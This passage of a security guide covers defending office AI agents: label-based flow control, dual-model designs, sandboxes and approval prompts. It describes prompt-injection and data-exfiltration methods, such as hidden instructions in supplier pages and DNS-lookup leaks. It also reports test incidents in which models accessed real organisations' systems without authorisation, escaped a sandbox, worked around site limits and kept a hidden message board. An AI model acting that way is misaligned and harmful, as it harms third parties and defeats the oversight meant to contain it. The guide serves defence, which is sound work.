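(*R*₁, *t*₁) combined with (*R*₂, *t*₂) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂))

The symbol ∩ keeps only the people in both sets, and "min" takes the lower level of trust. Only people allowed to see every input may therefore see the derived data, which is only as trusted as its least trusted input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

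The simplest systems apply this rule to the agent's whole context, because software can't easily tell which parts the model used. If the memo is in the context, the agent's next email gets the memo's label even if the email doesn't mention the price.

For the renewal, the company and the supplier may see the offer and the contract, anyone may see the price page, and only the company may see the memo. The supplier wrote the offer and the price page, so both are untrusted. The session starts with the officer's own request, which these systems usually treat as trusted and open to anyone by default.

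| What the agent reads | Label of the item | Label of the context afterwards | Email to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's request | Anyone, trusted | Anyone, trusted | Allowed |
| The offer | Company and supplier, untrusted | Company and supplier, untrusted | Allowed |
| The contract | Company and supplier, trusted | Company and supplier, untrusted | Allowed |
| The price page | Anyone, untrusted | Company and supplier, untrusted | Allowed |
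| The memo | Company only, trusted | Company only, untrusted | Blocked |

Labels can only become more restrictive as the agent reads more. Reading the trusted memo doesn't make the context trusted again, and reading the public price page doesn't make the contract public.

Fetching a web page also sends data, so the same labels restrict browsing. After reading the offer, the agent can still request the supplier's price page, because the supplier is on the offer's list of readers. It can't query a public search engine, which isn't on that list. After reading the memo, it can't fetch the price page either.

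The labels can catch the colleague's remark about 8% if the software applies them to each email separately. Costa and colleagues suggest that the addresses on each email could serve as its list of readers. The colleague sent that reply only to the officer, so the supplier isn't on its list, and opening it would have the same effect as opening the memo. If the software gave the whole thread one label, based on everyone who had taken part, the remark could be sent to the supplier.

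### Two rules for checking a tool call

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to enforce two rules. Under "trusted action", a tool call may go ahead if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. Under "permitted flow", a call that sends data may go ahead if every recipient is allowed to read that data. An action with consequences, such as deleting a file, must satisfy trusted action, while a call that sends data only has to satisfy one of the two rules.

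The purchasing agent fails the trusted-action rule as soon as it reads the offer. The software still lets its email through because the email satisfies the permitted-flow rule, as the supplier is allowed to see everything in the agent's context. Once the agent has read the memo, the email fails both rules, and the software either blocks it or refers it to a person.

Permitted flow limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. A hidden line on the price page could still make the agent send the supplier a foolish email, but the agent couldn't send the contract to a stranger, who isn't one of its permitted readers.

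Allowing an action that satisfies either rule can still leak the maximum price. If the agent reads only the contract and the memo, and nothing the supplier wrote, its context is still trusted, so an email containing the maximum price satisfies trusted action and goes out. Costa and colleagues argue that a release from a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional. But the agents in the simulated offices disclosed secrets when no attacker was present and the user didn't intend it. A company that worries about accidents should require permitted flow for every outgoing message and have a person authorise exceptions.

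One such exception is declassification, an authorised decision to let restricted data go to someone its label excludes. For example, the officer might decide to tell the supplier about an internal delivery deadline. Another is endorsement, an authorised decision to let less trusted data influence a protected action. The officer might endorse a new address in the supplier's email after phoning to confirm it.

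### Keeping outside text away from the model that plans

Almost every office task involves reading something an outsider wrote. If reading it makes the agent's whole context untrusted, the agent soon can't take any protected action. Several designs avoid this by keeping outsiders' text away from the model that chooses the actions.

#### The two-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model plans and can use tools, but never sees outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes things between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

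1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model receives only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the real text in front of the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and reports that it is ready.
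5. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

A hidden instruction in the email can ruin the summary, but it never reaches a model that could act on it. Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model may pass back a choice from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model removes the protection. The quarantined model could also write a message that persuades the user to paste private data into a malicious site.

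#### CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness in the earlier design, which Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. An instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model then sends the requested document to the attacker.

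DeepMind's own system, CaMeL, deals with this by tracking where each value came from:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, before any model reads outside text. The program fixes which tools the agent will call and in what order.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. Where a step needs something from a document, such as an address, the quarantined model extracts it.
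3. The interpreter records the source of every value and who may read it. An address taken from an email counts as untrusted because the email does.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the company's or user's policy. The policy might allow an email only to an address the user already trusts, and ask the user about any other.

For the renewal, the program might find the offer and the contract, fetch the price page, have the quarantined model write questions, and send them to the supplier's address on file. An instruction on the price page for AI systems to attach the buyer's budget papers couldn't add that step, because the program was complete before it fetched the page. Willison points out that this also helps privacy, since the company that runs the planning model never sees the documents, and a smaller model on the user's own computer could read them.

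The drawback is that the plan can't depend on what the documents turn out to contain, so CaMeL suits a task like "compare these two prices" but not one like "deal with whatever this email asks for."

#### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, wanted an agent that could handle some tasks of the second kind. Their system, FIDES, lets the model plan one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. It labels everything the tools return, and hides an item in a variable only if showing it would tighten the label of the context. In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to put the meeting in the calendar:

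1. The agent fetches the emails. Their text is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in variables.
2. The agent asks a quarantined model whether any of the emails requests a meeting. The software forces the answer to be yes or no.
3. The planning model looks at that answer.
4. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a fixed form.
5. The planning model creates the calendar entry by passing on the variable, without reading what is in it.

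The yes or no still comes from untrusted text, but a single bit is too little to carry an instruction, so a company can write a policy that accepts it. The planning model can also read a variable in full, but the model's context then takes on the variable's label, and later calls may fail.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Progent's developers also used. An agent with no protection fell for 152 attacks. With the label checks on, none succeeded, whether or not the agent also hid data in variables. Hiding made a difference to how much work got done when there was no attack:

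| Tasks completed, by setting | No protection | Label checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks in every area except travel, where GPT-4o often misused the variables. A stronger reasoning model, o1, raised the travel figure to 68%. But a better model can't recover all of the banking tasks, because many of them require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trusted-action rule forbids. A company whose staff ask an agent to pay forwarded invoices will probably face the same conflict.

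### What the 2026 designs add, and at what price

Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo. They argue that the comparison is unfair because the protected agent may not ask anyone for help, while the unprotected agent would, in a real company, need someone to approve each important action. They therefore counted how many tasks an agent finishes without asking anyone.

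#### Prudentia: planning around the rules

FIDES doesn't show the model the rules it enforces, so the model runs into blocks it could have planned around. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, gives the model the current label of its context and the rule for each tool. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it will make afterwards.

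On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without human intervention, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many interventions as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Some of the reduction in approvals comes from endorsement. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items that each need a protected action, a person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. However, someone who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email endorses that as well. The researchers deliberately left out an equivalent shortcut for declassification. Whether private data may go out depends on the situation, so a person decides on each call.

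#### APPA: recovering after a restrictive read

If the purchasing agent opens the memo by mistake, reading more data cannot restore its permission to write to the supplier. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove this for their own system and describe ways to continue. An authorised person or program can approve one specific message, but this doesn't change the label or allow the agent to send another. A trusted program can produce a version with the restricted content removed. The agent can also avoid the problem by reading in a temporary branch, which starts with a copy of the context and its label. The software discards the branch's context afterwards.

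A branch can return values in a fixed form, such as a ticket number or one of three severity levels. This keeps free text out of the main context, but an attacker who controls what the branch reads can still make it return a false value. Returning secret information in a fixed form also doesn't lift the restrictions on sharing it. If the branch answers "yes" when asked whether an offer is under the company's maximum, that answer remains company-only unless the company has decided otherwise in advance.

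Before running a call, APPA also checks the label that the call would produce. One of its test scenarios has a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in a single step. A check of only the agent's context before the call would let it through, because the context would not yet contain anything confidential.

When a call fails, APPA tells the agent which of these routes are open, and much of its usefulness comes from this. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of the tasks in Bench-Corp, a set of 20 business scenarios. It completed 35.0% without the suggested routes and 56.5% without branches. No attack succeeded against any of these versions.

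#### SPA: labels that last from one day to the next

Girrens and Wang deal with agents that keep results for later. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday, and nothing in Tuesday's session shows that the account number came from a stranger.

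SPA stores each result with its label. When the planning model prepares a later task, it sees a description of the stored result but not the contents. The label returns with the contents when the agent uses them. Like CaMeL, SPA has the model write a complete plan first. SPA checks every flow in the plan before running any tool, and stops if any flow fails the check. It doesn't let the model revise the plan, because repeated attempts might help an attacker.

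This is safe, but turning on the label checks cut the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks rejected about half of all runs, usually because the plan passed data from an outside source to a tool that required trusted input.

#### FlowSeal: checking records as they leave

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who extract secrets through clever requests, without injecting any instructions. One attack presents the request as shared work. In the renewal, the supplier might set up a shared page headed "Negotiation summary", fill in its own half and ask the buyer's agent to complete the rest. An agent told to watch for requests for information may not recognise this as one.

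The FlowSeal system labels sensitive records using information already in the company's systems, such as who sent an email or who may open a document. It tracks which of these records the agent has read. A program outside the model then intercepts every call that writes or shares something. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and classifies it as "safe" or "blocked". That model has no access to the conversation, so the supplier can't use the conversation to influence its decision.

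With DeepSeek-V3.2, the shared-work attack extracted 52.2% of sensitive items from an agent instructed to follow a strict consent procedure. With FlowSeal, it extracted 0.5%. In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, another attack's rate fell from 34.7% to zero. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%, and increased running time by 37%.

FlowSeal was much worse at sharing data that it should have shared. When the owner of the data would have agreed to a request, agents with FlowSeal passed on 32.7% of the items, against 61% to 86% for the other defences, mainly because the FlowSeal agents asked for consent less often. An officer whose agent withholds two thirds of what a supplier is entitled to see will look for a way to bypass the defence.

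#### Comparing the results

| Design | Benchmark and model | Attacks or leaks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | None (152 without protection) | 41.0% to 59.0%, depending on the setting |
| Prudentia | AgentDojo, o3-mini | None, by assumption | 59.1% without asking a person |
| Prudentia | WASP (web browsing), four OpenAI models | None (14.6% to 61.1% without protection) | 50.0% to 85.4% |
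| APPA | AgentThreatBench, three models | 0 of 720 | 64.2% to 76.7% |
| APPA | Bench-Corp, the same three models | 0 of 600 | 87% to 91% |
| SPA | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 nano | None (0.4% without label checks) | 29.0% |
| SPA | AgentDojo split over several requests, GPT-5.4 nano | 0.2% (0.3% without label checks) | 35.3% |
| FlowSeal | Scenarios from three privacy benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% to 3.3% of sensitive items | 72.4% |

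The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. For AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop any harmful call that reached them, so they didn't measure that zero. Their browsing tasks were posting a comment or upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading any untrusted text.

AgentDojo's attacks are also out of date. Kravchenko and colleagues left the benchmark out because leading models now resist its injections without any defence. Only four of 949 attacks succeeded against SPA without its label checks. The checks stopped those four but reduced the share of work completed by 24 percentage points. Buyers can't judge these systems by their AgentDojo scores, because the checks may still stop the newer attacks that a determined attacker would try.

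APPA's results come from harder tests and newer models, and the attacks in those tests did succeed against unprotected agents. In Bench-Corp, two set-ups based on FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of tasks and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. However, an independent comparison would be stronger evidence, because APPA's researchers wrote both Bench-Corp and the policies for FIDES, and those policies left out several conditions that Bench-Corp tests. Kravchenko also has an address at Archestra, a company with its own agent product.

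### How label tracking fails

#### Missing and wrong labels

The software enforces whatever the label allows. If someone labels the contract "company and supplier" but the copy in the folder has a colleague's comments in the margin, those comments may go to the supplier too.

Benchmarks hide this problem. AgentDojo came without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. That is a reasonable way to test the checks, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. It has to label tens of thousands of files that people saved without thinking about agents, and write a policy for every tool. Qu and colleagues consider this impractical when an agent uses many tools from outside developers. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that needs ordinary users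 to think about security policies.

APPA lets a company start with some labels missing. It treats missing labels as unknown, lets the agent continue, and tries to resolve a label only when a sensitive action depends on it. If no approved program can supply the label then, the action fails. The company can therefore add labels where missing ones block work, instead of labelling everything first.

#### Labels that spread until nothing can go out

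The rule for combining labels is cautious, and its restrictions accumulate. An agent that reads fifty files over a long task can send its results only to people who are allowed to read all fifty. One salary table in a folder of meeting notes can block every later email. Staff will then keep asking for exceptions or for the checks to be turned off.

Hidden variables and temporary branches both slow the spread of restrictive labels. Costa and colleagues also describe software that works out which items influenced an answer, then has the model rewrite the answer from those items alone. If the memo made no difference to the officer's email, the agent can rewrite the email without the memo in its context, and the looser label will be accurate.

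#### Influence through decisions

An agent can reveal a secret without copying any of it. FIDES tracks data that moves into a tool call, but not what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes. Suppose a policy lets the purchasing agent find out only whether an offer is under the company's maximum, and the agent accepts or declines accordingly. If the maximum is a whole number of thousands between 0 and 1,023, the supplier can find it exactly with ten offers, even though no email contains it. There are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities at the start, and each reply halves the number remaining.

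Shim and colleagues built an attack on the same principle. The attacker fills a shared page with true and false records about someone and asks the agent to tidy up by deleting the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but it leaves only the true records on the page. FlowSeal's checking model looks for such patterns and reduced the leak from 75.6% to 2.3%.

SPA is stricter. If an action depends on a condition, SPA gives the action the label of the data in that condition, so an acceptance that depends on the memo counts as company-only and can't go to the supplier. This closes the gap but also prevents the agent from negotiating. Costa and colleagues rejected full protection of this kind because it would almost forbid an agent to send anything after reading a secret.

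Untrusted text can also influence an agent's decisions, such as when the price page calls itself the cheapest on the market. Qu and colleagues want the agent's judgement *J* on a question *q* and a document *d* to stay the same when someone adds irrelevant text *δ* to the document, which they write as *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*). They find that CaMeL fully controls which tools an agent calls and what data goes into the calls, but does nothing towards this goal. Labels can't help much, because the agent has to read the price page to compare prices.

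#### Paths that the checks miss

Correct labels and a correct policy don't help if some part of the software never checks them. Microsoft 365 lets a company exclude emails and documents marked "Confidential" from Copilot. On 21 January 2026, customers first reported that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway. In an advisory quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a fix to its servers.

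The direct harm was probably small. Microsoft said in a statement carried by WFMD that the user had written the emails, so Copilot was showing people their own messages. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent messages presumably contained whole threads, including what other people had written. According to TechInformed, the public records of the incident don't include how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

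The same fault would have been worse in an agent that can send email. The purchasing officer's replies to colleagues about the supplier are in the Sent Items folder. If the label check skipped that folder, the agent could read those replies and its context would still appear safe to share with the supplier. Nothing would look wrong in the other folders, so an administrator who tested the policy only on the inbox would have concluded that it worked.

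### What a company can use now

The exclusion policy in Microsoft 365 is a finished product, and Office365ITPros recommends it to every organisation that uses the paid version of Copilot. It is much simpler than information-flow control because Copilot leaves the marked document out altogether, so there is no derived text to track. This works well for the memo, but many companies would also mark the contract "Confidential", and the agent needs to read the contract. A company that relies on such a policy should have a separate label for documents that no agent should read.

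FIDES has come closest to general use among the designs that track labels through a task. The documentation for Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, covers FIDES's labels, hidden variables and quarantined model. Kravchenko and colleagues used those features for their comparison. A company with its own developers could try FIDES on one well-defined task, but it would still have to supply the labels and write the policies itself.

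CaMeL, Prudentia, SPA and FlowSeal are still research systems. Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA to fit between an agent and its existing tools, including MCP servers, but so far the only evidence for it comes from benchmarks. An employer that buys a finished agent probably won't get any of these systems with it, but can ask the vendor what stops the agent from writing to an outsider after it has read a restricted document.

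For the renewal, the company can get much of the benefit manually by keeping the memo and the internal replies out of the session that writes to the supplier. That session's context then contains only information the supplier is allowed to see.

These designs check tool calls, and most assume that the tools do only what they are supposed to do. The software has no call to check when a connector quietly copies the contract to its developer's server, or when a script that the agent wrote and ran opens its own internet connection. SPA accounts for malicious tools and can run each tool in a container with no network access, which blocks such connections regardless of the labels.

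## Confining the agent in a sandbox

Suppose the company also lets the purchasing agent run code, and the agent writes a short script to compare the supplier's new prices with those in the contract. A hidden line on the price page leads the model to add a command that uploads the contract. Permissions and label checks apply when the agent asks to run the script, but if they allow it, they can't stop the upload once the script is running. A sandbox can stop it by limiting which files, processes and network addresses the agent's software can reach. The operating system enforces those limits on the programs inside the sandbox.

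According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks a command's text against permission rules before running it, whereas the sandbox restricts the program while it runs. The sandbox's limits therefore hold for any command the model chooses, even one that does more than its name suggests.

A sandbox can also reduce interruptions, because the agent doesn't have to ask for approval before each command that stays inside it. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide for users of Codex, says this reduces "approval fatigue", though it gives no figure. The company using the agent then depends on someone having set the sandbox's limits well.

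### What the boundary covers

A product's sandbox may cover only part of the agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands (text commands to the computer) and any programs they start. The agent's connectors and its tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it. The purchasing agent does most of its work through connectors to mail and files, so this sandbox would cover little besides the comparison script.

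The company could put the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine, which would also confine its file tools and any connectors running on the same computer. But some connectors run elsewhere. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that remote MCP servers connect from OpenAI's service, while others connect from the customer's own environment. The remote traffic wouldn't pass through a firewall around the customer's environment, so the company has to limit the remote connectors through their permissions.

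### Files, processes, network and credentials

By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but they can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords. To prevent leaks, an administrator has to restrict reading too. For the renewal, the company could copy the offer and the contract into one folder and block the agent from reading anything else. That would keep the memo away from the script, but only if the agent had no connector to the shared drive.

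The sandbox blocks changes to some files even inside the project folder. Claude Code loads its settings from these files, so a command that could edit them might give the agent more access the next time it started.

The sandbox's limits have to apply to every process a command starts, or a script could escape them by launching a second program. Claude Code and Codex both apply them this way. Exceptions to the sandbox are its weak points. Some software doesn't work in a sandbox, so Claude Code lets users exclude it, and an excluded program runs with the user's full access. Claude Code may also offer to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. A person usually has to approve the retry, but if an existing rule already allows the command, it runs without a prompt. An administrator can turn retries off.

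On Linux, Claude Code controls egress (data leaving the agent's environment) by giving sandboxed commands no network connection of their own. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested address against a list. Software that doesn't use the proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect.

A sandbox's limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the files it can read, and without file limits, it could alter the system to gain network access.

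Finally, the company can keep passwords and access keys outside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends a credential broker, a program that adds the secret to an approved request after the request leaves the agent's environment. Claude Code can similarly give commands a placeholder, which its proxy replaces with the real key. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs software, then removes them before the agent starts work. These methods prevent the agent from leaking a key, but the agent can still send mail without seeing the mail password, within the scopes the company has granted.

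The two products start from different defaults:

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No, someone has to turn it on | Yes |
| Where can commands write? | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| What can commands connect to? | Nothing until someone allows an address | Nothing until someone allows network access |
| On Windows itself | Commands run without a sandbox | Codex uses a Windows sandbox |

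Telling staff in a policy to "use a sandboxed agent" would therefore have different effects in the two products. By default, Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing. A company can change that setting so that the program does not start.

### Choosing what the agent can connect to

The company has three main options for network access, and each stricter one costs more work or usefulness.

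| Option | Cost | What sandboxed code can still send out |
|---|---|---|
| No network | The agent's code can't fetch live pages or install software | Nothing directly |
| A list of allowed addresses | Someone has to maintain the list, and tasks stall at new addresses | Anything, to an address on the list |
| A list, plus a proxy that inspects traffic | The proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and someone has to write rules for what it finds | Anything the rules don't recognise |

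OpenAI uses a version of the second option for its own staff. Its policy allows expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026). The blocked addresses include pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. For web searches, the staff's agents use OpenAI's stored copy of the web, so a search doesn't fetch live pages from third-party servers.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has separate settings for network access and its address filter. Turning on only network access gives the agent's commands unrestricted access to the internet.

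#### Why an allowed address can carry data out

An address identifies a service, but many services deliver data to millions of people. Anyone can open an account on GitHub, so an agent that can upload to github.com may be able to upload to a stranger's account. Anthropic gives GitHub as an example of an address that is too broad to be safe. Agents also posted the 13,000 internal screenshots there, and many companies would have to allow the site because their developers use it every day.

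Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default. It filters by the site name the program requests, so it can't inspect what the agent sends or verify where the connection ends. A company can replace it with a proxy that inspects the contents, but that proxy can read everything the agent sends, including any passwords, so the company has to protect it well. The new proxy also takes over the filtering, so Claude Code's own list of allowed addresses no longer applies to the traffic it handles.

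#### Why name lookups count

Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's name to get a numerical address. The lookup can pass through several servers to one controlled by the name's owner, who may learn something from it even if a firewall then blocks the connection. A company that filters web traffic but lets the sandbox look up any name therefore still leaves a way for data to get out.

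*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports findings that the security firm Zenity Labs published on 24 September about Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents that work with customer records. An outsider could put hidden instructions in a public enquiry form, which Salesforce saved as a customer record. When an agent later processed the record during normal work, the instructions could make it collect company names and deal sizes and send them out through name lookups. Salesforce's control for removing untrusted links from agents' output didn't stop this. The attacker didn't need a Salesforce login, and no employee had to click on anything.

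Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the flaw in its link control on 18 August. The fix closed the route Zenity had found, but the agent still had access to customer data and still read text from strangers. The researchers warned that other companies' agents have the same combination. A map of who can write to the agent's sources would have included the form, and name lookups belong on that map as a sink.

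Codex checks the result of a DNS lookup before it allows a connection, and blocks hostnames that resolve to private addresses. OpenAI calls this check a best effort and advises companies to also control outbound traffic at a lower level of the network if they expect hostile DNS servers.

### Lockdown Mode

People who use ChatGPT in a browser can't configure a proxy, but they may be able to turn on Lockdown Mode. OpenAI announced it for business and institutional plans in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It disables features that an attacker could use to get data out, and they stay disabled whatever the model outputs. OpenAI designed it for people at high risk, such as executives, and says most users don't need it.

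Browsing in Lockdown Mode uses only stored copies of web pages. Deep research, agent mode and file downloads are off, and ChatGPT may not show images. The purchasing officer could still upload the offer and the contract and ask for a comparison. But the stored copy of the supplier's price page might be out of date, which is a serious drawback for a price comparison, so the officer should check the live page.

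Administrators need to decide separately which connected apps to allow. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* explains that the mode doesn't automatically switch off every app in workspaces managed by an administrator, so a company could turn it on and still have an app that sends email. OpenAI advises against letting an app send or change anything unless the administrator can confirm that a malicious person won't see the result. An email to the supplier fails that test if the supplier's page contains the hidden instruction.

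Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, and users with personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat. It also doesn't stop hidden instructions from reaching the model, so an uploaded file could still distort the comparison. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents all leaks.

### Where the sandbox runs and how long it lasts

A sandbox on the user's own computer takes the least work to set up, but it shares the machine with the user's other files. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates containers as medium to high effort. A dedicated virtual machine takes more work than a container and gives the strongest separation because it has its own operating system. The company can also rent a virtual machine from the agent's provider, which takes almost no setup but leaves much of the configuration to the provider.

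Data inside a sandbox can still leak, even with stronger isolation. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can take anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. Isolation also doesn't keep documents from the model provider, because the agent sends what it reads to the model no matter where the agent runs.

The company also has to choose between creating a fresh environment for each task and reusing one across tasks. A reused environment keeps installed software and unfinished work, which saves time on long projects, but whatever one task leaves behind can affect the next. After an agent has worked unattended, Anthropic advises people to review the folders it could write to, because a changed settings file could cause code to run outside the sandbox at the next launch. The renewal needs only the offer, the contract and the supplier's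 prices, so the company loses little by deleting the environment afterwards.

Giving each task a fresh environment doesn't help much if the tasks share a persistent service. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers said that agents in one of the company's tests had used an internal software store as a message board for weeks, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI rebuilt the system and deleted the board, but the agents created another.

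### Tests that reached the real internet

Several AI developers found in 2026 that models had gone beyond their tests and attacked real organisations. The models were taking part in hacking exercises, usually without the safeguards that the public versions have, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an office agent would misbehave. Most didn't involve breaking out of a sandbox, which makes them more useful for learning about configuration.

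Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left the connection open without either company knowing.

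Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't block its access. Here it probably made matters worse, because the models could treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends writing these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and also enforcing them in the network.

Trying to open a website from the test machine would have revealed the open connection in seconds. Someone who instead read the records of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, picked at random, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

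In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September, it had found a fourth incident and said that the models had also pursued the task recklessly and dismissed evidence that their targets were real. It still believed that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected a hacking challenge to the internet. It ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

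No agent broke out of the institute's sandbox, so a stronger sandbox with the same network settings wouldn't have helped. The institute needed either a narrower list of addresses the agents could reach or someone watching. It had no monitoring designed to follow the test live, but general monitoring caught the unusual traffic. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the lack of monitoring was the common factor in the year's incidents.

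A correctly sealed sandbox can still fail. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An office agent is much less likely to look for such a flaw, but the incident is a good reason to keep valuable data and passwords away from any agent that doesn't need them.

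#### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a program that watches tests live, blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked its testing partners to block all connections except the one to the model, keep the keys for that connection outside the environment, and verify the set-up before every test. Its own computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default.

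*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around the sites' restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is drastic, but simpler to verify than a long list of permitted sites.

### What the sandbox can't tell about an email

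If the sandbox allows the purchasing agent to email the supplier, it will allow any email to that address, whether the text asks about delivery dates or gives the company's maximum price. A proxy that inspects outgoing emails could search for the exact figure, but it would miss the price if the agent wrote it in words or described it as "8% above your offer".

Keeping the memo out of the environment protects it better, as long as no connector gives the agent access to the mailbox or the drive. But some tasks require the agent to both read a confidential document and message an outsider. For those, the company has to check what the message contains, either by using labels on outgoing data or by having a person read the message.

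### Checks an owner can run

The person responsible for an agent can test its sandbox in an afternoon, using made-up data:

1. List everything that runs outside the sandbox, including connectors, excluded programs and services on the provider's computers.
2. Ask the agent to run a command that creates a file outside its folder. The command should fail. If the agent offers to retry outside the sandbox, refuse.
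3. Put a false password in a file the agent shouldn't read. Ask the agent to open it with its file tool, then with a command. Both attempts should fail.
4. Ask the agent to open a website that isn't on the list, again with both its web tool and a command. Then ask whoever runs the company's name server whether a lookup went out anyway.
5. On a spare machine, remove a component that the sandbox needs and start the agent. It should refuse to run.
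6. If each task is supposed to get a fresh environment, leave a file in one and look for it in the next.

The third and fourth checks use two methods because Claude Code's sandbox settings don't control its file and web tools, which follow separate permission rules. The agent also has to run the commands itself, because commands a person types into a Claude Code session usually run outside the sandbox. Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox, so an owner can test the sandbox's limits without relying on the model to run the commands.

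The checks need repeating after every update and every change to the list of addresses, because the agent may start normally even when the company's limits aren't in force. Anthropic's separate sandbox program, for example, starts even if it can't find the company's settings file, and applies its built-in limits instead.

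## Deciding what people must still approve

A sandbox can't assess an email's content, so someone still has to read each message to the supplier before it goes. An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person confirms the action. As under the old chatbot rule, the officer looks at the data and decides whether it should leave. But the officer can judge only what the prompt displays, and only if a prompt appears.

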